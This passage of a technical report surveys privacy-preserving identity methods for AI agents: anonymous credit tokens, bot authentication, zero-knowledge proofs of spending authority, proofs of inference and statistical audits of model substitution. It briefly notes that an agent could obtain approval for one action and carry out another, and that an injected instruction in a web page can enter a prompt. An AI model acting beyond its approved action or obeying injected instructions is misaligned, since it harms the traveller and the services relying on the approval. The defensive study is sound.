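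1. The agent picks two random numbers, *k* and *r*, and sends the point *K* = *k* · *H₂* + *r* · *H₃*. The number *k* is a nullifier, which the agent will reveal when it spends the credential so that nobody can spend it twice.
2. The airline chooses the balance *c*, say 100 credits, and returns the signature

   *A* = (*G* + *c* · *H₁* + *K* + *ctx* · *H₄*) / (*e* + *sk*),

   where *sk* is its private key, *e* is a random number that it also sends, and *ctx* encodes the context, such as the current hour. *G* and *H₁* to *H₄* are fixed public points.
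3. To make a request that costs *s* credits, the agent reveals *k*, *s* and *ctx*. It proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid signature for them and that *c* − *s* is not negative.
4. The airline checks that *k* is new and records it. It then signs a credential for the remaining balance, with a new nullifier that the agent has chosen and kept hidden.

The airline sets the starting balance in the second step, but after that it never sees how many credits the agent has left. Hiding the balance keeps the site from using it to track users. In a simpler scheme that Cloudflare describes, the site reads and updates the balance openly, so it could give one user an unusual balance and recognise that user by it on the next visit. To prove that its hidden balance is not negative, an agent with 99 credits left writes the number in binary, as 1100011, then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that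 the digits represent the balance.

ACT also resists the quantum attack on ARC. The point *K* perfectly hides the nullifier inside it, and each credential has a new nullifier, so stored records contain no common secret to recover. A quantum computer could still forge credentials.

Each credential works only once, so the agent has to wait for the airline's reply before making another request. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) describes this as an advantage because it stops several programs from using one credential at the same time. The wait would slow down an agent that needs to load 30 fares at once, although the agent can hold several credentials or spend 30 credits on one larger request.

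If the connection fails after the agent spends its credential but before the new one arrives, the agent has neither. The airline can store its reply and resend it, but may delete it after a time limit. A dishonest site could also take the credits and send nothing back. Schlesinger and Meunier acknowledge that the agent has no cryptographic defence against this and could only avoid that site in future.

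The same power lets the airline cut off an abusive user. When a request looks like part of an attack, the airline refuses to issue the next credential, without having to find out who the user is. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, a presentation to the working group, Schlesinger adds that sites can give different users different limits without harming their privacy, though this is true only if many users receive each starting balance, since the issuer sees that number.

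### Comparing the three schemes

| | Blind RSA tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures from the issuer | One per request | One for up to *N* requests per site | One at first, then one after each request |
| Requests in parallel | Yes | Yes | Only with several credentials |
| Cutting off one user | No | No | Yes, by refusing the next credential |
| Data sent with each request, for a limit of 100 | 300 bytes | 1,248 bytes | 1,314 bytes |
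| Server time for 100 requests, including issuance | 273 ms | 75 ms | 179 ms |
| Site needs the issuer's private key | No | Yes | Yes |
| A quantum computer could link past requests | No | Yes | No |

The sizes for ARC and ACT are calculated from the formulas in the March 2026 drafts, with 32 bytes for each point and number. They differ greatly from Cloudflare's October 2025 measurements of 288 bytes for an ARC request and 1,867 for an ACT request. The version of ARC that Cloudflare measured had no proof that the counter was below the limit. Adding that proof removed almost all of ARC's size advantage, and requests in both schemes now grow by 128 bytes each time the limit doubles.

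The times come from Cloudflare's 2025 measurements of credentials with a limit of 1,000, so ARC's current version would be slower than the table suggests. Cloudflare concludes that issuing and checking tokens currently takes a server less time than checking a request made with an anonymous credential. Its figures support this for VOPRF tokens, which take about 0.16 ms each, but not for Blind RSA tokens, which take 2.7 ms, more than either credential. However, the issuer does nearly all of the work for Blind RSA tokens, so a site that only checks them takes 0.04 ms for each.

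For a single airline, the private key may be the bigger obstacle. ARC and ACT use the same key to issue credentials and to check them. If the airline and the hotel shared a key, the hotel could create credentials for the airline's site, so both drafts require one organisation to be both issuer and site. A company like Cloudflare can do this for all the websites it protects, but its credentials work only on those websites. A February version of *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) also defined a variant that anyone can check with a public key, but it relies on pairings, which are elliptic-curve operations that take more computation.

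Cloudflare also describes ways to combine the schemes. One adds a blind-signature token to each ARC request, and the site issues a new token only if the agent behaves. A site that withholds the new token locks the agent out of every other site that accepts the credential. The agent also has to finish its request to one site before it can contact another. Another approach uses ARC only to enter a site and ACT from then on, so each site manages its own balance.

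With ACT, the site can deduct more credits for suspicious behaviour. The airline might deduct one credit for a fare search and 20 for a failed login. A traveller who mistypes a password once can still make 80 searches, while a program that tries stolen passwords runs out of credits after five attempts. This works better than blocking a user over a single odd request, because many attacks can be recognised only over several requests.

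### Anonymous Bot Authentication step by step

If the airline issues its own credentials, it needs to know that each one goes to a different customer of the AI company. The company could send a signed statement about the customer, but if that statement were unique, the airline could recognise the customer whenever they came back for a new credential. **Anonymous Bot Authentication**, the proposal by Rescorla and Barnes, replaces the statement with a proof about it. The proposal covers bots of every kind, and any organisation that sites trust can vouch for them. Applied to the AI company's customers, it would work like this:

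1. **Vouching.** The AI company checks that the customer meets its policy, for example by having a paid subscription, and gives the customer's agent a signed statement. The agent can use this one statement at any number of sites.
2. **Proof.** When the agent first contacts the airline, it proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid statement from the AI company. It doesn't show the statement.
3. **Marker.** The proof includes a marker that depends on the statement, the airline's domain name and the current hour. The agent can make as many different proofs as it likes, but they all contain the same marker until the hour ends. The airline refuses a marker it has already received. The hotel gets a different one, so the two companies can't match them.
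4. **Credential.** If the marker is new, the airline issues an ARC credential for 100 requests.
5. **Requests.** The agent uses this credential for each request. The next hour brings a new marker, and the agent can obtain another credential.

The airline learns only that the AI company has vouched for this agent and that the agent has not yet obtained a credential this hour. It can't link the agent's requests to one another as long as the agent stays within the limit. The limit applies to each clock hour, so a user could make 100 requests at 12:59 and another 100 at 13:00. An airline that can't handle such bursts needs shorter periods with lower limits.

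The proposal has two stages so that the agent can produce one proof an hour, covering 100 requests, instead of one per request. This proof, made in the second step, uses a general-purpose system that can prove almost any statement. Rescorla and Barnes say that such systems require far more computation and data than ARC.

Rescorla and Barnes published a new version of their draft on 19 July 2026, three days before the working group dropped ARC. They had described ARC as only one possible way to build the system, and a builder could probably issue ACT credentials in the fourth step instead. The airline could then cut off an abusive agent for the rest of the hour, because the marker would stop it from getting a replacement credential, but the agent would have to make its requests one at a time.

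| A site can | A site cannot |
|---|---|
| Limit the requests of each client | Block or admit a particular bot by name |
| Admit only clients that meet a condition, such as non-profit status, certification or payment | Audit what a particular bot has done |
| Separate bots from people, if their vouching parties differ | Give a particular bot its own content or limit |
| Recognise approved clients when they change or share network addresses | Build up a reputation for a particular bot |

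Sites could get around some of these restrictions by asking for vouching parties with very narrow policies. A vouching party that approved only three companies would work almost like an allow list. But sites could then narrow down an agent's company to one of three, and agents would have to collect a separate statement for every such list.

For rationing fare searches, these restrictions hardly matter. For a disputed booking, the airline still needs a reference that the AI company can trace.

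### How anonymous credentials fail

An anonymous credential hides a user only among the active holders of the same kind of credential, so a vouching party with few customers gives each of them little protection. Rescorla and Barnes therefore favour a small number of vouching parties with broad policies. Alternatively, an agent can prove that its credential comes from one of several vouching parties with equivalent standards, without showing which. The site then has to give all these parties' customers the same limit. A site could still try to find out which party an agent uses by changing its list of accepted parties, so agents need a way to check that everyone receives the same list.

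As with group signatures, a dishonest issuer can identify users by giving each a separate key, because a credential passes the check only with the key that signed it. The ARC and ACT drafts make this harder by having the agent send only the last byte of the key's identifier when it requests a credential. But one byte can distinguish 256 keys, which would divide a million users into groups of about 3,900. Schlesinger and Meunier advise issuers to keep few keys active at once, but a dishonest issuer would ignore that advice. A better remedy is a public record of the keys, so that agents can compare the key they received with those on record.

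Agents should check the context in the same way. In both drafts, the site can choose this 32-byte value, which becomes part of the credential. A site could therefore recognise every user by choosing a different value for each. Schlesinger and Meunier recommend deriving the value from the current period, which would give every user the same one.

**Shared and sold credentials** do limited harm because copying a credential doesn't increase the total usage it allows. If a customer copies an ARC credential for ten friends, all the copies produce the same 100 tags at the airline, so together they get only 100 requests. With ACT, only the first copy to reach the airline works, and the airline rejects the others because they reveal the same nullifier. The AI company can also keep hosted agents' credentials on its own servers, where customers can't copy them, although a customer could still sell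 the account login.

However, a buyer can benefit from credentials that their owners aren't using. Most of the AI company's customers won't contact the airline in a given hour, so someone who collected credentials from 1,000 of them could make 100,000 requests. Rescorla and Barnes describe a simple form of this **collusion**, in which two clients that use different sites lend each other their unused allowances. The cryptography doesn't prevent this because each credential is valid and stays within its limit. The airline can cap total requests from the AI company's customers, but a low cap would also block honest travellers at busy times.

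An attacker may not need other people's credentials if registration is as easy as it was on Moltbook. As with any quota, the remedy is to tie each statement to something that is hard to obtain in bulk. Rescorla and Barnes give a $100 payment and proof of a company's legal existence as examples. At $100 each, the 1,000 registrations would cost $100,000, but the fee would also keep out many hobbyists. A subscription the customer already pays for is a better basis for the AI company's statements because it adds no cost.

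Sites can also ignore the credential and **track the IP address**. Schlesinger and colleagues state that ACT does not protect against this. A hosted agent usually shares its addresses with many other customers, but an agent on the traveller's own computer needs a shared proxy to hide its address. Faz Hernandez and colleagues present ARC as a way to make proxies more practical. Many sites count requests by address and so treat people behind a proxy with suspicion. A credential lets these sites count requests without relying on addresses.

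ACT also reveals when each request arrives and how many credits it spends. If the airline charges 37 credits for a rare type of search, it can guess that two such searches a minute apart came from the same agent. Fixed credit charges for common actions and small random delays make this harder. Browser cookies or logging in to the traveller's profile would undo these precautions. The agent should therefore compare fares in one session and open a new one, with no stored cookies, before it gives the airline the traveller's name.

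## Using zero-knowledge proofs for an agent's authority and its model

A traveller's delegation credential shows the airline whether an agent may spend $590 on a ticket, which rate limits can't do. But the credential may also contain the traveller's name, full budget and reason for the trip. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent can prove that it has permission to spend the $590 and keep the rest private. Similar proofs can establish which model wrote a piece of text, although they require far more computation.

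### A proof small enough to check by hand

Schnorr's protocol, published in 1991, is one of the simplest zero-knowledge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) illustrates it with small numbers, which the example below reuses with a different challenge. Every result is a remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be replaced by their remainders after division by 11.

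The agent's secret is 7. Its public value is 13, the remainder of 2⁷. To show the airline that it knows the exponent behind 13:

1. The agent picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The airline replies with a random challenge, 4.
3. The agent calculates 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, takes the remainder after division by 11, and sends 9.
4. The airline checks that 2⁹ equals 8 × 13⁴. Both sides leave a remainder of 6, so it accepts.

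The two sides match because 13 is 2⁷, so 8 × 13⁴ equals 2 raised to the power 3 + 4 × 7.

A cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to only one challenge. Suppose someone could also answer the challenge 5 correctly, with the response 5. The two responses differ by 4 and the challenges by −1, so the secret must be −4, which is 7 when exponents repeat every 11 steps. Anyone who can answer two challenges can therefore work out the secret. A cheat here has a 1-in-11 chance of guessing the challenge, but real protocols have far too many possible challenges to guess. The agent must never use its random number twice, because anyone who saw its responses to two different challenges could calculate the secret in the same way.

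The airline learns nothing about the secret except that the agent knows it. Anyone could fake a record of the exchange, even without the secret, by choosing the response 9 and the challenge 4 first, then calculating the opening number that fits, which is 8. The real exchange convinces the airline only because the agent sent the 8 before it saw the challenge. Real protocols use numbers far too large for the airline to find the secret by trial and error.

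The agent can avoid the exchange of messages by using a hash of its opening number as the challenge. If the hash also covers the airline's nonce and the booking details, nobody can reuse the proof for a different booking.

Schnorr's protocol alone would not protect the traveller, because the public value 13 identifies the agent as well as a name would. But cryptographers have extended the idea to any statement that a computer can check quickly when it has the right secret data, which for the booking is the delegation credential.

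### Proving what the agent may do

Suppose the traveller's bank signs a credential that contains a name, the agent's public key, a limit of $600, the permitted type of purchase and an expiry date. The bank should sign it rather than the AI company, which could otherwise invent a customer. The agent can use the credential in four ways:

| What the agent does | What the airline learns |
|---|---|
| Shows the whole credential | Everything in it |
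| Reveals selected fields | The limit is $600 and the credential expires on Friday |
| Proves a predicate, which is a condition that is either true or false | The limit is at least $500 |
| Proves that this request fits the policy | The traveller's permission covers this $590 booking |

In a simple form of **selective disclosure**, the bank adds a random number to each field, hashes the fields separately and signs the list of hashes. The agent then reveals one field and its random number, and the airline checks them against the list. But the list and its signature are the same on every visit, so the airline and the hotel can match them. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead suggests signature schemes such as BBS+, which let holders prove they have a signature without showing it.

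A **predicate proof** also hides the exact limit. The agent first commits to the limit *v* by sending

*C* = *v* · *G* + *r* · *H*,

where *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve and *r* is a random number that hides *v*. The airline subtracts 500 · *G*, which gives it a commitment to *v* − 500. The agent then proves that this hidden difference fits into 32 binary digits. If the limit were $400, the difference would be −100, which wraps round to an enormous number in this arithmetic, and the agent could not produce the proof.

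Repeated questions can still reveal the limit. An airline that asks whether the limit is at least $500, then $750, then $625, halving the range each time, can find any whole-dollar limit below $1,000 in ten questions. The agent should prove only that the limit covers the price of the ticket it wants to buy.

Gopalakrishna measured predicate proofs between two agents at a trading firm. One agent proved that a client's order was below a $10 million cap without revealing the order's value, $7.35 million. The fast version used Bulletproofs, an established method for proving that a hidden number lies in a range. A simpler version proved each binary digit separately.

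| Proof | Size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs, 32-bit number | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Bulletproofs, 64-bit number | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Sixteen 64-bit numbers in one Bulletproof | 928 bytes | about 173 ms | 13.7 ms |
| Digit by digit, 32-bit number | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |

These times come from one virtual processor. Gopalakrishna timed the complete procedure only with the slow version, which took 1.5 seconds, so the total for the fast version is an estimate, but a few milliseconds would hardly matter in a booking.

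The system worked over both MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. Neither has a standard place for a proof, so Gopalakrishna added one. The receiving server refused orders with no proof, an altered proof or a proof made for another order. It also rejected all 2,000 random forgeries, but that test checks only the software, because the security depends on the mathematics.

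Gopalakrishna notes that the 2024 regulation on the European Digital Identity Wallet names zero-knowledge proofs as a way to validate a statement without revealing the data behind it. A wallet that can prove its owner is over 18 could use the same method to prove that an agent's spending limit is high enough for a purchase.

### Valid proofs about false input

An agent could invent a limit of $10,000, commit to it and produce a valid proof that the limit is at least $500. The proof covers only the number in the commitment and doesn't link that number to the bank's records. Gopalakrishna calls this the **source-integrity gap**.

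The bank can close most of this gap by signing the commitment. It would have to sign a new one for each service, because the airline and the hotel could recognise a commitment they had both seen. The agent could instead prove in zero knowledge that the bank's signature on the credential covers the committed number, but the 6.2 ms does not include this proof. Either way, the bank's record may be wrong. If a thief logs in to the traveller's account and raises the limit, every later proof will still be valid.

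Some sources, such as an old database, can't sign anything. For these, Gopalakrishna proposes using a TEE to run the program that reads the number and makes the proof. The attestation report includes a hash of the commitment, the predicate, the nonce and the order, and the proof's challenge depends on a hash of the report, so an attacker can't combine a genuine report with somebody else's proof. The design must also protect the machine's identity, for instance by proving facts about the report without showing it.

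Gopalakrishna tested the design only with a mock signing authority whose secret anyone can calculate, so the tests show that the procedure works but not whether it is secure. Real hardware would also solve only part of the problem, because a report identifies the program that read the number but not where the number came from. To prevent the machine's operator from supplying a false number, the program has to set up its own encrypted connection to the database from inside the TEE.

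### Tying the proof to one request

A proof that the spending limit is at least $500 doesn't show that the traveller wanted this flight. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose proving four things together: the agent knows the secret behind its identifier, the request matches a public hash, the circumstances match another public hash, and all of this satisfies the policy. Without the match between the request and its hash, an agent could use a proof for a $90 ticket to buy one for $590.

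Their prototype implements only some of this:

| Intended guarantee | State in the prototype |
|---|---|
| Only the holder of the agent's secret can make the proof | Implemented |
| The policy's private data stays hidden | Implemented |
| The proof applies to one request | Implemented for a whole plan, without separate fields for the action and its target |
| Nobody can use the proof twice | Enforced by the server's list of used nonces |
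| The proof applies to one version of the policy | Partly implemented |
| The proof applies to the stated circumstances | Not implemented |
| The agent carries out the action that the server approved | Not implemented |

Making a proof took 352 ms and checking it took 309 ms, both including the time to start the software. The proof was 805 bytes. Such a check is fast enough for a booking, but the policy was very small, with 531 arithmetic constraints. The proof system also needs a set-up in which somebody generates secret values and then destroys them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Changing the policy's logic requires a new set-up.

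The prototype's conditions also don't require a bank or anyone else to have signed the private data, so the source-integrity gap remains. Its 531 constraints are too few to compute a SHA-256 hash, which normally takes tens of thousands, so the software probably hashes the plan outside the proof. If so, nobody can reuse the proof with a different hash, but the proof doesn't show that the hashed plan is the one that satisfied the policy.

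Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a proof of authorisation doesn't control what the agent does next. An agent could get approval for one action and carry out another. This matters more when the agent acts through a tool that nobody else checks than it does for the flight, where the airline issues the ticket itself and can compare the booking with the approved hash.

### Permission that passes through several agents

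The traveller's agent may pass its permission to a comparison agent, which passes it to a booking agent. According to Otsuka and colleagues, each step must narrow what the next agent may do, but no deployed standard lets a service verify this across several steps.

Several proposals use signatures to prove an agent's authority. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) defines a token for MCP and A2A that carries the rules for a whole chain of delegations. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) proposes signed "Delegation Grants" that can only reduce an agent's permissions. A service can check such a chain by following the signatures, but it can also see who delegated to whom.

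Delegatable anonymous credentials hide the delegation chain from the service. *PCC* (2026) explains that in earlier schemes the size and shape of the data needed for a proof depend on the chain. The holder, or a company that makes proofs on the holder's behalf, can therefore learn how many steps the chain has. Some schemes hide a user only among others at the same level of the chain.

For one flight, it's easier to avoid the chain. The booking agent can send the exact booking back to the traveller's agent, and the traveller's agent can then prove directly to the airline that the traveller's permission covers it. If the other agents have chosen a $700 ticket and the limit is $600, the traveller's agent can't produce a valid proof.

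### Showing that a person stands behind the agent

If the airline gives each person one discount code, it only needs to know that the agent acts for a person who hasn't already had one, not that the agent has a particular permission. A **personhood credential** shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which person, and its issuer gives each person only one credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* cites a 2024 paper on these credentials by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues.

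If the credential produces a separate pseudonym for each site, as Direct Anonymous Attestation can, ten agents with the same owner will share one pseudonym at any given site, so the site can use it to count people but not agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that no similar method can establish that an agent is unique, because copying an agent takes almost no effort.

These credentials depend on a check outside the cryptography, such as a scan of a face or a passport. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents whose owners have died, requires every agent to have a human owner. It acknowledges that this guarantee is only as strong as the personhood check's ability to keep out increasingly capable agents. People can also lend or sell their credentials, and a valid credential doesn't show that its owner approved a particular purchase.

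A badly designed registry can undo the privacy. In Lin and colleagues' system, people prove that they are real without giving their names, then register their agents on a public blockchain. Each agent's entry contains the address of its owner's entry, so anyone can list all of an owner's agents. If the airline learns the traveller's name from a ticket, it can link the name to every agent on that list.

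### Turning a model's answer into a provable statement

None of these proofs shows which model chose the flight. An agent's identity document may include a hash of its model, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) calls the hash "inert metadata" because nothing connects it to the model that is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that each response came from a particular model, rather than one a routing service substituted to save money.

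To prove this, the provider has to express the model's entire calculation as equations. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, does so as follows:

1. **Fix the weights.** The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to them, which works like a hash. If the weights are public, anyone can recalculate the commitment.
2. **Replace approximate arithmetic with whole numbers.** Models normally use rounded decimals, and their results can change with the order of additions or the number of requests a GPU handles together. One changed word can alter all the words after it. *Sable* rounds each weight to a whole number from −127 to 127 and looks up functions such as exponentials in fixed tables.
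3. **Write each step as an equation.** The proof works with remainders after division by a prime number of about 2.1 billion. If the prime were 23, a dishonest provider could claim that 5 × 5 = 2, because 25 leaves a remainder of 2. Solberg therefore limits every value so that no calculation can exceed the prime.
4. **Fix the random choices.** Models often choose among likely words at random. The customer supplies a nonce that determines these choices, so the provider can't pick a result it prefers. Another rule fixes where the reply must end, which prevents the provider from cutting it short.
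5. **Check the equations at random points.** The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation.

Matrix multiplication accounts for much of a model's work, and a verifier can check it using random numbers with less work than repeating it. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, 1 and 3, and adds the first column of the claimed result to 3 times the second, which gives 85 and 193. Combining the columns of the second matrix in the same way gives 23 and 31, and multiplying the first matrix by these two numbers also gives 85 and 193. If the provider had changed an entry in the claimed result, the two answers would almost certainly differ, as long as the verifier chose the random numbers from a large enough range.

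Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes about a billion steps, while this check takes about three million. *Sable* uses a related method called sumcheck, in which the prover does most of the remaining computation.

### What it costs to prove the model

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. zkLLM, published in 2024, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved inference for the much smaller GPT-2, which took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Solberg. Two systems from November 2026, *Sable* and Anthropic's FlashProve, handle much larger models. FlashProve is now open source, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

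| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, in a 2026 test | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 s of GPU time for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

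A token is a word or part of one. The figures for FlashProve come from Solberg's comparison. *Sable* and FlashProve each ran on one GPU, *Sable* with up to 188 GB of ordinary memory and FlashProve with about 260 GB. Checking a *Sable* proof took 19 seconds on one processor core.

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token *Sable* proof at 6.4 cents, and the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text. Pogorelec gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. If the travel agent used its model 20 times for a booking, at 4,096 tokens each, *Sable* would add about $1.28 and 31 minutes of GPU time. The price may be acceptable for an expensive ticket, but the airline would have to sell the seat before the proof was ready.

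These results show that proofs of inference are now possible for models with tens of billions of parameters, though they are still too slow to run before each step of an agent's work. Some recent assessments are therefore out of date. Gopalakrishna excluded such proofs because zkLLM took 15 minutes to produce one, and Bicakci considered them prohibitive for models of this size.

*Sable* reveals a little about the model's weights in every proof, and a customer could reconstruct them all after about 19,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve protects the weights, but by default it proves only one token, the most likely next one. It doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

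Customers also get a slightly different model. *Sable*'s whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project, aims to avoid changing the model by proving the calculations that providers already run. Proving took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the method hides private data is unfinished.

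The proofs that need the least computation check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the source of the zkLLM test in the table, describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals those along a sampled path through the model. The commitment took 5.8 ms and verification 12.4 ms, and the proof was about 3.4 MB. This method gives less certainty than checking the whole calculation, because the sample may miss a small change made by the provider.

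The airline can't easily use any of these proofs. To check a *Sable* proof, it would need the full prompt, which mentions the traveller's medical condition and job interview. The traveller, or an auditor acting for them, is a more suitable verifier. A valid proof only shows that the model produced this reply to this prompt, so the proof would still be valid if a web page in the prompt contained a false price or an injected instruction.

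### Testing a model from its answers

Statistical checks use only the text a provider returns, so they don't need the provider's cooperation. *API-TAIL* tests whether a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely each reply would be if that model had written it. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all these scores together, so the test first corrects for a common shift, then counts the replies that are still extremely unlikely.

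An audit with *API-TAIL* took 200 requests, cost less than $0.16 in charges and needed two to eight minutes on a GPU. When a provider diverted 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. Two older methods detected nothing under the same conditions. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one experiment, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

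The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. Even a rate this low matters if few providers cheat. In the group of experiments with the 6.9% rate, the test caught every provider that diverted 10% of requests. If 50 of 1,000 providers did so, the test would flag all 50, along with as many as 66 honest ones. A repeat audit would clear some of the honest providers, but not any whose unusual settings cause a false alarm every time.

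Complete substitution of one model for another is easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sent five test questions 50 times each and compared the answers with stored answers. This method distinguished all 240 pairs of different models from honest services, including pairs from the same family.

Agents present a further difficulty because they have long conversations with their models. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies providers that switch models partway through a conversation. The new model can pick up traits of the old one from the existing text, which makes the switch harder to detect. A test that gives the advertised model the same conversation detected 81% of switches between closed models and 90–100% of switches between models that the researchers ran themselves, apparently with false alarms in 5.6% of cases.

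### Choosing between statistics, proofs and hardware

| Method | Example of its cost | What the customer relies on | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical check | Under $0.16 in charges and up to eight GPU-minutes per audit | The provider does not recognise the audit and treat it differently | The service as a whole probably does, or does not, use the advertised model |
| Proof of inference | 6.4 cents and 92.5 seconds of GPU time per request | The cryptography and the right commitment to the weights | These weights produced this exact reply |
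| Attestation by a TEE | About 200 ms per request in Omega, after start-up | The chip maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and the measured software | Approved software used the measured model for this request |

Attestation is the most practical way to check every request, because it is fast and works with the ordinary version of the model. However, it is vulnerable if someone steals or forges the signing key, which a proof of inference doesn't depend on. If the provider refuses to cooperate, a statistical check is the only choice.

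Auditors could greatly reduce the total cost of proofs of inference by requesting them for only a few replies. Suppose a provider has to keep its records and prove any past reply on demand. If it diverts 10% of requests to another model, an auditor who picks 44 replies at random has a 99% chance of choosing at least one that the provider can't prove. At *Sable*'s prices, the 44 proofs would cost about $2.82. However, the provider would have to store the travellers' prompts, including their medical details, for as long as an auditor might ask for a proof.

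## Judging how ready these methods are for agent identity systems

An airline that wanted to start checking agents in December 2026 could buy some of the methods described so far from a cloud company. Others exist only as documents that nobody has implemented. A proving time in milliseconds or an IETF draft number can make a method look more finished than it is, so it helps to judge them all by the same tests.

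### A scale with five steps

| Step | Test |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Somebody has published a description that others can criticise or try to build. |
| Measured prototype | Somebody has built the part that does the work and published results. |
| Draft standard | A standards body has adopted the specification, and the text is still current. |
| Finished standard | The body has published a final version that separate companies can implement. |
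| Large-scale use | Many people or organisations depend on the method in production. |

A method can skip a step, as TEE attestation did when chip makers sold it for years before the IETF published a common format for reports. It can also fall back to an earlier step, as the rate-limited credentials called ARC did in July 2026. The table below gives the highest step each method has reached and still holds, first for any use and then for AI agents.

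| Method | Any use | AI agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | Large-scale use | Measured prototype | Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell it. The published results for agents come from research systems. |
| Agent-specific attestation (model, instructions, tools) | Measured prototype | Measured prototype | Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail have published timings. No working group has adopted the proposed token format. |
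| Ownership endorsements | Large-scale use for AMD's provider key; measured prototype for TEE Anchor and DCEA | Proposal | Amazon's machines use AMD's key, and Intel ships software for its own version. The timings are for servers in general. |
| Privacy Pass | Large-scale use | Measured prototype | Cloudflare runs it for web visitors. For agents, it has timed the cryptography. |
| ARC | Measured prototype | Measured prototype | Cloudflare timed an early version. The working group has abandoned it. |
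| Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) | Measured prototype | Measured prototype | Cloudflare timed it. The February 2026 drafts were individual submissions. |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Proposal | Proposal | The draft describes a design without measurements and uses ARC as its example credential. |
| Private delegation credentials | Measured prototype | Measured prototype | A proof about a spending limit takes 6.2 ms, but that leaves out the proof that a bank signed the limit. |
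| Proofs of inference | Measured prototype | Measured prototype | *Sable* and FlashProve work on large models but are too slow to run before each step of an agent's work. |

### Why success with browsers and servers does not carry over

Privacy Pass has the best record of the privacy-preserving methods. Cloudflare has used it since 2019, and it now handles billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post. That record comes from people's browsers, which need a token only occasionally, whereas an agent may load 30 fares at once.

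Privacy Pass's seven years in production are even weaker evidence about its two successors, ARC and ACT, because they use different cryptography. For example, that experience did not reveal ARC's weakness against quantum computers, which Patton described and ACT does not share. There is still little evidence that anyone will use ACT for agents. In November 2025 Schlesinger told the working group that Cloudflare and Google were exploring it for limiting AI agents, and that Chrome and Firefox were looking at similar technology for the web, but this interest does not commit any of them to deploying it.

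The figures for TEEs need the same care. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in 15 industries by the market research firm IDC, which found that 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. The reported uses included agents that work on regulated data, so some companies already run agents in TEEs. But a bank that does this to keep its cloud provider away from customer records is mainly using the isolation. If it checks attestation reports at all, it checks its own machines against measurements it calculated itself. The airline would be checking a stranger's machine, which is much harder, and the survey figures do not show how many companies let outsiders check their machines.

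Workload identity, which gives a program a short-lived credential in place of a permanent secret, involves a similar difference in who checks whom. Lombardo reports in *Assembly Required* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs log in to their platforms this way. But those programs belong to customers with accounts, and the airline has no account for an agent it has not dealt with before.

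### Which IETF drafts are still alive

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after at most six months unless someone updates or replaces it. An individual draft has its author's surname in the file name. If the file name starts with "draft-ietf", a working group has adopted the document and now controls the text.

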